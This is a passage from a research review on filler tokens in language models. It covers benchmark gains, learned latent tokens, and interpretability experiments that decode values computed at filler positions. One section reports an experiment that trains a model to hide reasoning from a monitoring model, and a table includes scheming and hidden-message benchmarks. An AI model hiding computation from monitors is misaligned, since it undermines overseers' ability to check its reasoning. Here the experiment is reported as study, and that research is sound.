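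Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned larger models with pauses between the steps of written solutions. This raised average mathematics scores by 1.7 to 6.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. More than half of the largest gain came from one competition set, AMC23, on which ordinary fine-tuning had lowered that model's score. When they put the same number of pauses between the question and the answer instead, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters lost 0.9 points in mathematics and gained 1.4 in programming. This placement is the most similar to a row of dots, and its results are as mixed as those Goyal and colleagues got from fine-tuning alone.

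### Reserved tokens that stop being empty

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave a model 64 new tokens with no meaning and trained it to write short sequences of them in place of a chain of thought. In the first part of training, the model reads a question and a written solution, followed by a sequence of the new tokens. The answer tokens can attend to the question and the new tokens but not to the written solution, so anything useful in the solution has to pass through the activations at the new tokens.

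Next, the model produces its own sequence from the question alone and trains on that sequence together with the correct answer. After three rounds of both steps, reinforcement learning rewards sequences that lead to good answers. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary written reasoning) | 82.4% | 1,205 |
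| written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| new tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| new tokens, full training | 90.8% | 144 |

The full method performs almost as well as written reasoning with less than a tenth of the tokens. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't achieve this, so the written solutions were again important early in training. Pause tokens did worse than the untrained model on all three main benchmarks with all three models. This comparison puts pause tokens at a disadvantage, because the untrained model could write out its reasoning while the model with pauses wrote very little.

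The model chooses the new tokens separately for each question and can build on its earlier choices, as in a written chain of thought, so the tokens are not filler in the way a row of dots is. Each choice among 64 tokens can carry up to six bits of information. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the tokens, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order matters. The tokens were meaningless at first and became a code through training.

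### Training a large model to use filler

Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B, which benefits from ordinary filler only in some settings, to make better use of it. They first used supervised training, in which the model imitates examples. The examples were filler sequences and answers to arithmetic problems from Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit from filler. They varied the type of filler, the selection of problems, and whether the model had to imitate the whole output or only the answer.

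Qwen's accuracy improved in every version, but it improved just as much without filler. This would be expected if the useful computation happens in Claude's activations. The filler is the same counting sequence or row of dots each time, so Qwen can learn to copy it perfectly without learning what Claude computes over those tokens.

Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on imitation, so it could in principle discover a use for the filler. The model saw ten solved examples with various kinds of filler, wrote a filler sequence of its own, and then answered. For each problem it made 32 attempts. A correct answer earned a reward R of 1 and a wrong one 0, and each attempt counted in training according to

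A = (R − R̄) / R̄

where R̄ is the average reward of the 32 attempts. If only two of them succeed, R̄ is 0.0625 and each success counts 15; if half succeed, each counts 1. Rare successes therefore have a large influence. The researchers applied this signal only to the answer and not to the filler tokens before it.

The model nevertheless came to use some kinds of filler much more than others. On four-digit multiplication, it settled on the NATO alphabet ("alpha bravo charlie"), colours and fruits after about 30 training steps. On arithmetic with several operations, the kinds it used most kept changing until late in training. It also produced kinds of filler that weren't on the list, such as cities and shapes.

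These preferences poorly predict which filler helps. Before training on multiplication with a free choice of filler, NATO words raised accuracy by 2.9 points. After 114 steps, they lowered it by 1.7 points, and counting and dots had become the most helpful kinds. Since training never rewarded the filler directly, some of the preferences may be side effects of changes to weights used for both the filler and the answer.

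Training raised the model's multiplication accuracy without solved examples or filler from 42.0% to 66.5%. But filler no longer reliably improved accuracy. On 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% with random numbers supplied by the researchers, and 73.30% with random numbers it wrote itself. Neither score with filler differs from the score without it by a statistically significant amount.

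Baherwani and colleagues found a small effect on the variety of answers. They compared pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, with pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures, while a model with an even chance on every problem scores 50% on pass@1 but 99.6% (1 − 0.5⁸) on pass@8. In the filler experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@8 but hardly changed pass@1. On multiplication, self-written filler raised pass@8 by only about one percentage point over sampling without filler.

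The researchers speculate that the model uses the filler positions to hold several candidate answers at once, and that training spreads the model's capacity over more candidates without making the best one more accurate. They acknowledge having no direct evidence for this, and that more varied attempts alone would produce the same numbers. The model writes new filler for each attempt, so different filler might lead to different answers. To test this, they propose drawing several answers from the same stored filler activations. If most of the variety disappeared, it would have come from differences in the filler rather than from the model holding several candidates at once.

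Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train the model to hide useful work in readable text. It received two school mathematics problems and wrote reasoning for each, but only the second answer counted. In one version, a monitoring model lowered the reward if the first piece of reasoning contained anything relevant to the second problem. The trained model solved 96.5% of the second problems, but not by hiding work in the first piece. Removing that piece lowered accuracy to 94.4%, and replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy completely, so accuracy depended on something being there, whatever its content.

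### What a model can express and what it learns

In theory, a transformer with enough filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0, but training has achieved only a small part of this. Training succeeded on 3SUM and parity when the examples showed how to divide the work between positions, and on ordinary text when even partial use of the filler tokens helped. Qwen3-235B had neither advantage when it was trained on four-digit multiplication. Its only feedback was whether the final answer was right, and it could increase its reward by getting better at multiplying without filler tokens.

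Pfau and colleagues expected large language models to start using filler if ordinary text contains enough problems that a model can solve in parallel and enough examples of how to split them up. They doubted that adding whole numbers was a rich enough task for filler to help large models. Yet when Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to recall a single fact and add a number to it, filler raised its score from 54% to about 72% without any special training.

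## Do current language models benefit from filler tokens they were never trained to use?

Many current language models answer more questions correctly with filler tokens, even though nobody trained them to use them. The gain ranges from nothing to about 30 percentage points, depending on the model, the task, the kind of filler and the rest of the prompt. Part of the gain may come from a change in how the model interprets the prompt, but the better-controlled results are hard to explain without extra computation.

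### From no gain to a gain

In 2023, language models did not seem to benefit from filler tokens. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), replaced a model's written reasoning with dots and found no benefit, according to Brauer and colleagues. This tests whether written reasoning helps because of its content or only because it gives the model more tokens before its answer. If only the extra tokens mattered, dots should have helped about as much as words.

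Informal tests in the same year found no gain from filler in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 either. GPT-4 was a puzzling exception. Filler raised its accuracy on GSM8k problems by about ten percentage points, but by little or nothing on three other kinds of maths problem.

In posts from 2025 and 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported gains from filler tokens in newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Brauer and colleagues, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions, which chain three facts, from 18% to 34%. For example, to give the atomic number of the element named after the country whose capital is Warsaw, the model has to get from Warsaw to Poland, then to polonium, then to 84. Greenblatt also found that repeating the question instead of adding filler could help.

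### Facts, letters and equations

Brauer and colleagues tested open-weights models, which anyone can download, on four kinds of question. The table compares the models' accuracy with no filler and with a well-chosen amount.

| Task | Sample question | Right answer | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93? | 128 | 54% → 72% | not tested |
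| Two-fact addition | What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon? | 80 | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | What is the last letter of the capital of Haryana in India? | h | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 164 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

For one-fact addition, the researchers first asked the model for each fact on its own and kept only facts it got right at least three times out of four. Missing facts therefore rarely explain why DeepSeek V3 fails on nearly half of these questions without filler. It can recall how old Mozart was and it can add, but it often can't do both before it has to answer.

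The equations require no outside knowledge. The real prompts also define irrelevant variables, so the model has to pick out the ones it needs. Kimi K2 did so badly on the original version that the researchers gave it an easier one with smaller numbers. Its scores in the last row are therefore not comparable with DeepSeek's.

The largest gain came on the equations, where each step needs the result of the one before, even though filler adds no serial depth. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, which is probably enough depth for the four steps in the sample question (102, 81, 243, 164). Filler may help by giving the model more positions at which to carry out these steps reliably.

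Counting filler gave DeepSeek V3 a small but statistically significant net gain on two-fact addition, though it also made the model miss some questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Of the 1,500 questions, 135 flipped from wrong to right. Judging by the significance test that Brauer and colleagues report, just over 80 must have flipped from right to wrong, which leaves a net gain of about 50.

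Even a very large model may benefit little from filler tokens. Qwen 3 480B went only from 43% to 47% on letter positions and did not improve on addition.

Reinforcement learning for written reasoning evidently doesn't stop a model from benefiting from filler tokens. Kimi K2.5 had this training, unlike DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The researchers started its reply with an empty reasoning block, which made it answer directly. Filler dots then raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations.

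### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues cast a wider net, with 13 models and two main tasks. One was multiplying two four-digit numbers. The other was arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, along the lines of ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder of a division. Each model saw ten solved examples and then the same 1,000 problems, with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are the results for 11 of the models:

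| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
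| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The asterisks mark models whose results may suffer from selection effects. Changes of one or two points are mostly within the range of chance.

No open-weights model improved clearly on the arithmetic, although several did on multiplication. Many of them solved few of the arithmetic problems without filler, and Baherwani and colleagues think that filler only helps a model that can already do a task to some extent. GPT-5.5 solves nearly everything without filler, so it has almost no room to improve. Filler seems to be most useful for problems just beyond what a model can solve without it. A model's starting ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sonnet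 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 have similar arithmetic scores without filler and only Sonnet improves with it.

Whether filler helps also depends on the task. Kimi K2.5 gained 15 points on the equations of Brauer and colleagues but nothing on nested arithmetic here. On a third task, counting the variables in code, all 17 kinds of filler helped Qwen3-235B, but most of the other models did so well without filler that their scores were too close to distinguish them.

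Qwen3-235B's zero in the table is also partly due to the use of counting as filler. Other kinds of filler raised its multiplication score after ten examples. Almost every kind helped Opus 4.5 to some degree, none hurt it, and counting helped most. Random tokens helped it with arithmetic but not with multiplication. A model that gains nothing from one kind of filler on one task may therefore still gain in another setting. However, testing 17 kinds also makes it more likely that one will appear to help by chance, so Baherwani and colleagues put more weight on effects that appear in several settings than on any single comparison.

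### Filler that the model writes itself

In most of these experiments the researchers put the filler into the prompt or the beginning of the model's reply, but a model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5 examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. In 71% of 1,300 attempts at the equations, it wrote the requested filler dots and then answered. In 21% it skipped the dots and answered immediately, in 7% it wrote the wrong number of dots, and in 1% it reasoned in words despite the instruction.

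On the attempts that followed the format, the model's accuracy was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler. Excluding the other attempts could inflate these scores if the model followed the format more often on easy questions. If all the excluded attempts were wrong, the gain from dots would disappear. That is unlikely, especially since the model also improved on this task when the researchers supplied the filler and didn't have to exclude any attempts.

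Opus 4.5 solved 82.0% of the multiplication problems when it wrote the word "pause" repeatedly before answering, and 80.7% when the researchers supplied the same filler. One would expect the scores to be close, because a transformer computes much the same vectors for a given text whoever wrote it.

One drawback of letting a model write before it answers, however, is that it may start to reason. Baherwani and colleagues found explicit reasoning in roughly 60% of Opus 4.5's outputs and 90% of Opus 4.6's when they asked these models to count before answering arithmetic problems. They discarded those outputs, but a model tends to reason on hard problems and answer easy ones directly, so the remaining outputs come disproportionately from easy problems.

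Discarding outputs had raised Opus 4.5's measured accuracy by about ten points. The outputs that remained were 67.4% correct. The researchers then started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it would continue with a number. With this change, it reasoned in fewer than 1% of cases, and its accuracy with counting filler was 57.0%.

The same remedy wasn't available for Opus 4.6 because its interface doesn't let outsiders write the beginning of a reply. Its 30-point gain on arithmetic, the largest in the table, therefore has an asterisk. Judging by the published margins of error, the score with filler comes from only about 80 of the 1,000 problems, and the score without it from about 400. If those 80 were the easiest, Opus 4.6 might have solved most of them without filler too. Its true gain could be similar to Opus 4.5's 11 points, but these data can't show whether it is.

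### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, after both of these studies. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a quick filler test of it. Astra was instructed to give its answer as the first token, and the interface recorded no hidden reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 replies. The filler was again counting, from 1 to N. The table gives the change in percentage points; a dash marks an unfinished run.

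| Benchmark | Accuracy without filler | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +6.5 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Hash (a serial reasoning task) | 20.4% | +1.1 | +2.2 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Decoding hidden messages | 84.6% | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 | – | – |
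| Scheming, numerical answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −12.3 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

The gain on competition mathematics is large and grows steadily until it levels off between 100 and 1,000 numbers. On the science questions, the gain is clearly distinguishable from chance only with 500 numbers. Astra solved other tasks, such as following a chain of ten lookups, almost perfectly without filler, so it had little room to improve.

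Scores on the scheming benchmark fell instead, by 14 points after just ten filler numbers. The benchmark has only 106 questions, but the losses at 10, 50 and 100 numbers are too large to attribute to chance.

The test used one answer per question, and some runs stopped when the credits ran out. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer. If so, each filler position gets more serial computation than in an ordinary model, and Astra's gains may not carry over to models without loops.

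### Extra computation or a different prompt?

Filler might help by putting the model in a different mode, as an instruction to be careful might, rather than by giving it extra positions. Shi and colleagues (2025) favour this kind of explanation. Baherwani and colleagues report that Shi's group attributes gains from meaningless tokens to a shift in the network's activations, and reproduced the gains by intervening in the model as it ran.

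One way to tell the two apart is to move the filler. Filler in front of the question changes the prompt just as much, but its positions can't attend to the question. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Opus 4.5 and the word "pause":

| Where the filler stands | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| no filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
| after the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
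| after the question, with no mention of it in the instructions | 80.8% | 51.7% |

Filler tokens after the question helped on both tasks, while filler before it made no clear difference. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain on their tasks from filler before the question. The last row shows that filler helps even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the model isn't responding to an instruction to use the extra tokens.

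The prompt explanation could still hold if a cue only works just before the answer, but the effect of length makes this less plausible. Ten numbers are as recognisable a cue as 500, so they should give most of the benefit. Yet Astra gained six times as much on competition mathematics from 500 numbers as from ten, and DeepSeek V3 needed between 100 and 500 filler items for its best scores on one-fact addition. If the filler positions themselves are useful, accuracy should rise with length and then level off once the model has all the positions it can use. At very long lengths accuracy falls again, perhaps because the question is then a small part of a long and repetitive text.

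The solved examples can't be the source of the gain. As Brauer and colleagues point out, the examples have the same structure in every condition, while the gain varies with the length, position and type of filler.

The type of filler can affect accuracy, which complicates the view that filler helps only by providing extra computation. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about equally on one-fact addition, as one would expect if only the number of positions mattered. But when the researchers scrambled the numbers or letters, accuracy levelled off about ten points lower, even though the number of positions was the same. Scrambled filler was still better than no filler, so the most natural reading is that the extra positions help and an irregular sequence interferes.

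With no solved examples in the prompt, filler made of random numbers or the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication. With five or ten examples, these types were among the most helpful, and types that had helped without examples did worse. If filler only supplied room to compute, adding examples shouldn't reverse the ranking.

Across all 17 types of filler, adding 100 tokens without examples raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points, but the types differed widely, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. With ten examples, the average gain was almost the same, 0.8 points, but the standard deviation fell to 1.2. Without examples, a row of random numbers after a multiplication problem could easily look like part of the problem. Examples show that the numbers are part of the format and come before every answer. If this explanation is right, much of the variation between types comes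 from confusing prompts, and once examples remove the confusion, filler helps this model only a little.

Qwen3.5-397B shows an extreme prompt effect. On a local copy of the model, Baherwani and colleagues measured 90.6% accuracy on multiplication with ten examples and no filler. Adding Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, adding the word "pause" lowered it by 78.9 points, and adding animal names or the NATO alphabet lowered it to almost zero. The model could still multiply, but it dropped the short answer format and produced very long outputs. Filler with only a quarter animal names was enough to cause this. Without examples, the model scored 0.0% with or without filler.

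The way a provider runs the model can affect accuracy as much as filler does. Without filler, Qwen3.5-397B solved 99.3% of the same multiplication problems through the online service that the researchers used to compare 13 models, almost nine percentage points more than the local copy.

Astra's losses on the scheming benchmark also look like a prompt effect. They are worst with ten numbers and shrink as the filler gets longer, the opposite of what happens in competition mathematics. Ten extra positions are unlikely to overload a model that handles 500. The model may confuse the numbers with the numerical answers this benchmark requires, and longer sequences may be easier to recognise as filler, but nobody has tested this.

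Filler evidently can confuse a model or make it break the required format, and these effects are sometimes far larger than any gain. But they are a poor explanation for the gains of Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Astra on their better tasks, because those gains depend on the filler's length or on its coming after the question. The argument against this explanation is weaker for Qwen3-235B, since one of its gains survived when the filler positions had no access to the question.

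### How much filler is worth next to written reasoning

Baherwani and colleagues describe the gain from filler as small compared with the gain from written reasoning on the same problems. If a model that writes out its steps would solve nearly all of these problems, the share of errors that filler removes is roughly the share of written reasoning's benefit that it provides. That assumption seems reasonable for a few steps of arithmetic, but less so for competition mathematics.

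| Model and task | Gain in percentage points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, two-fact addition | 3.0 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, nested arithmetic | 11.2 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, multiplication | 10.0 | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3, system of equations | 29.9 | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, competition mathematics | 12.4 | 54% |

Even in these favourable cases, filler leaves about half of the errors or more uncorrected. It also uses tokens inefficiently. DeepSeek V3 needed at least 100 filler items to reach 72% on one-fact addition, while writing "35 + 93 = 128" would take about ten tokens and show both the fact and the sum.

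Filler also isn't the main reason newer models can do more without written reasoning. With neither filler nor written reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 39% on the competition problems and Astra scored 77%. Their prompts differed somewhat, but the 38-point gap is three times Astra's largest gain from filler.

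## What do language models compute at the filler positions?

On several tasks, DeepSeek V3 uses the filler positions to process the question. It holds facts and partial results there, and its answer shifts when researchers replace these with facts and partial results from another question. But some gains from filler have a different source. On multiplication without solved examples, Qwen3-235B gained about as much from filler when the filler positions had no access to the question as when they did.

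### One question inside DeepSeek V3

Suppose the model reads "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", then the label "Filler:", ten dots and "Answer:". It has to recall 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. Brauer and colleagues gave 1,000 questions of this kind, each with ten dots, to DeepSeek V3, which got 244 right. They compared its activations on these questions with those on the other 756.

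The attention weights, which add up to 100% for each position in each layer, show a route from the question through the dots to the answer position, where the model produces its answer. Brauer and colleagues measured them on the simpler one-fact questions. With or without filler, 70% to 90% of the answer position's attention goes to the instructions and solved examples. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, this falls to 3% or 4%, and the dots receive 13% when there are ten of them and 18% when there are a hundred. In the middle layers, 5% to 12% of the dots' own attention goes to the question, and about a fifth of the later dots' attention goes to earlier dots.

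The researchers call this a relay from question to filler to answer. Dots might attract some attention simply because they are present, but in that case a hundred dots should attract far more than ten. However, attention weights show only which positions a position reads from, not what information it gets from them.

The logit lens gives a better idea of the content. Brauer and colleagues applied it to the two-fact questions at every layer and position, ignored all tokens except numbers, and counted how often the right number came first. These are the best places to read each value when the model answers correctly:

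| Value | In the example | Best place to read it | Right number comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| first atomic number | 74 | the label "Filler:", layer 50 | 78.7% |
| second atomic number | 6 | one of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| sum | 80 | the answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The first atomic number appears at the beginning of the filler and the second further along. But the model processes all the dots at once, and both numbers are clearest at almost the same layer, so it seems to recall them at about the same time and add them in the last layers. The sum's high score is unsurprising, because the model is about to output it. The scores for the two atomic numbers are more informative, because the model never outputs them.

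The first atomic number is clearest at the label, which comes after the question and before the first dot. A label in that position can evidently serve the same purpose as a dot. Without filler, the model has hardly any positions between the question and the answer. The sum is still easy to read at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers are faint there and no longer clearly separated.

When the model answers wrongly, it has usually recalled both atomic numbers. They are the two highest-ranked numbers across the filler in 55.4% of wrong answers, compared with 34.0% of correct ones. The correct sum is among the top two in only 2.0% of wrong answers, compared with 21.7% of correct ones. The atomic numbers probably rank higher in wrong answers because the sum takes one of the top two places less often. Kimi K2 shows the same pattern, so both models seem to fail mostly at the addition.

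On questions about letters in the names of capital cities, by contrast, DeepSeek V3's activations reveal the right city in 58.3% of correct answers but only 47.9% of wrong ones. In some of the wrong answers, the model apparently never recalled the city.

The readings could depend on the lens or on the researchers' compressed copy of the model, which stores most weights in four bits. The researchers also tried the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which accounts for how a change at one layer affects later ones. They found the same layer and position for all three values, with scores within two points. The model at its original precision gave similar results, except that the best position for the second number moved by four.

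### Swapping the contents of the dots

A value that researchers can read may still play no part in the answer. To find out, Brauer and colleagues transplanted KV-cache entries from one question to another. Take two questions that add the same number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128) and Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93 (42 + 93 = 135). The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the Kierkegaard question, the donor, and save the cache entries for the filler positions.
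2. Run it on the Mozart question, the target, and replace its entries for the filler positions with the saved ones, in every layer.
3. Let the model answer, and check how highly it now ranks 135.

The question about Mozart stays in the prompt, and only the contents of the dots come from the other run. If the dots contained the same thing for every question, the transplant would change nothing.

| Task and filler | Pairs of questions | Rank of the donor's answer | Model outputs the donor's answer |
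|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, 100 dots | 500 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| System of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| Two-fact addition, first number, 50 dots | 405 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |

On one-fact addition, the effect grew with the number of dots. The share of full swaps rose to 22% when the model had gotten the donor question right and the target question wrong.

In most cases the donor's answer moves up the ranking but does not reach first place. This is expected if the answer position combines information from several sources. It can still attend directly to the original question, and the transplanted dots conflict with that question. The partial swaps therefore show that the dots influence the answer, but not that they alone determine it.

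On the equations, the transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, mostly to a number that was neither its own answer nor the donor's. Disruption of the calculation could account for these changes, but it would not explain why the donor's particular answer rose by more than 200 places.

One-fact addition doesn't show whether the dots pass on Kierkegaard's age or the finished sum. Both questions add 93, so the model would move towards 135 in either case. Pairs of questions that add different numbers could distinguish the two. If the dots held only the age, the model should move towards 42 plus the target question's own number.

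In the two-fact experiment, the questions in each pair share one element and differ in the other. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find the filler positions where the varying number ranked first in more than 15% of examples. For the first number, 12 of the 53 positions met this threshold. Transplanting only these 12 raised the donor's answer by 65 places, 93% of the 70 places gained by transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12 places and never produced a full swap. The two shares sum to more than 100% because the effects of different positions aren't additive. For the second number, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect.

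This result also supports the logit lens, because the positions where a number is readable are largely the ones that matter for the answer. It doesn't prove that computation at those positions improves accuracy, since the model might do there what it would otherwise have done at the answer position. But filler placed before the question, where the model can't attend to the question, didn't improve accuracy on these tasks, which suggests that the computation at the dots does help.

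### Reading the values without knowing them

So far the researchers knew which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues also built a decoder that works without this knowledge and needs no training. An earlier paper, *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), had applied the logit lens to a small model trained on the 3SUM puzzle with filler. The new decoder reads large models that had no such training, in four stages:

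1. It records the model's vector at every layer and every filler position.
2. It applies the logit lens to the upper half of the layers, which gives each token a probability. From this it subtracts the token's average probability at the same layer and position over many questions of the same kind, so that tokens common to all of them drop out. It keeps the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position.
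3. It adds up each token's scores over all layers and positions and keeps the 50 highest.
4. It gives this list to another language model, the judge, and asks which numbers or which concept the first model was working on. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

In one published example, the list begins with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". A Chinese expression for "number five", the symbol "Np" and the fragment "Californ" appear a little further down. The question was evidently about boron (element 5) and neptunium (element 93). Their atomic numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, which may be why "Californ" is in the list.

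The table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the decoder put the hidden value among its first two guesses. For two-fact addition, both numbers had to be among those guesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as judges.

| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
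| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

To check that the judge wasn't guessing from what such questions usually contain, the researchers gave it the list from a different question of the same kind. Its success rate fell to around 1%.

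Two further controls tested the source of the judge's advantage on two-fact addition. When the researchers removed everything but the numbers from the list, Sonnet did no better than the decoder without a judge, at 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.1% for Kimi K2. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet's success rate fell to 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2.

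Brauer and colleagues are mostly right to conclude that the judge selects numbers already in the list and doesn't generate them. But in the last control, Sonnet still named both numbers in 39.2% of cases for DeepSeek V3, although the list no longer contained them. It must have worked many of them out, most likely from the elements' names. A name is also weaker evidence of computation than a number, because the question contains the name and the model could copy it to a dot's position.

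For two-fact addition, the scores without a judge are therefore a safer measure of what the model computed. DeepSeek V3's 35.2% is a strict count because the sum often takes one of the top two places. Both atomic numbers are among the top ten in 76.5% of cases.

The equations contain no helpful names, so the judge adds nothing there. They also allow a check on copying, because the question states one value in the chain and the model has to compute the rest. In the sample question, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79:

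| Step | In the example | Among the decoder's top five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| starting value, given in the question | 51 | 22% |
| first product | 102 | 42% |
| value of the second variable | 81 | 95% |
| second product | 243 | 86% |
| answer | 164 | 65% |

The number that the model could have copied is the hardest to decode, so the decoder is mainly detecting computed values. The early steps may be hard to decode because the decoder does not use the lower half of the layers, where the model may already have completed them.

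### A single pass with more room

For the equations, Brauer and colleagues also compared where the values appear in DeepSeek V3 under three conditions (no filler, 25 dots and written steps), using 500 examples of each.

Without filler, all the values in the chain appear at the answer position, with the early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the filler positions. With written steps, each value appears just before the model writes it. The filler computation thus looks more like the model's ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like a written solution with the words left out.

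The researchers caution that this is a visual comparison on one task and doesn't prove that the two methods use different algorithms. Part of the result follows from the transformer's design, since dots add positions but no layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) also describes filler computation as one forward pass over a longer context. The comparison also shows that DeepSeek V3 uses these extra positions without having been trained to.

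Storing the values in several places may make the model less likely to lose one during the computation, but nobody has measured how reliable each step is with and without filler.

### Gains that don't depend on reading the question

Baherwani and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-235B, and their results are harder to fit into one explanation. On the task of counting variables in code, they compared animal names, which helped a lot, with Fibonacci numbers, which helped little. They ran the model with Fibonacci filler but replaced the vectors at all the filler positions, at one layer, with those from a run with animal names. They then calculated how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

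recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

| Layer with replaced vectors | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 111% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |

Replacing the vectors at any tested layer up to layer 30 recovers more than 90% of the difference. Baherwani and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit emerges in early layers, but add that the early vectors may only steer later computation.

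Patching layer 0 already recovers 95%. The vectors there contain little more than which tokens are present, so the patch is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names in the text. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the same effect in its own patching experiments. High recovery in the early layers therefore doesn't show that the model has done useful computation there. The decline in recovery after layer 30 is more informative. By layer 70 of 94, new filler vectors no longer help, so the relevant information has probably already moved from the filler to the answer position.

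Probes give better evidence that these positions process the question. Baherwani and colleagues averaged the vectors across the filler and trained probes to predict the right answer, with chance at 20%. The probes were at chance at layer 0, but at layer 75 they reached 70.0% with animal names, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler. The animal names are the same for every question, so any information about the answer must have come from the question. The probes don't show that the model uses this information.

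On multiplication, the researchers blocked the filler positions from reading certain parts of the prompt:

| Examples and filler | What the filler can't read | No filler | Normal filler | Blocked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, counting | everything before it | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| none, counting | the question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| ten, random numbers | the question | 63.9% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

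The first two rows use the same kind of prompt, but their scores without filler differ by 15 points. Something else must have changed between the two experiments, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The gains are also just a few points on about 1,000 problems. But in every row, the blocked filler helps about as much as the normal filler.

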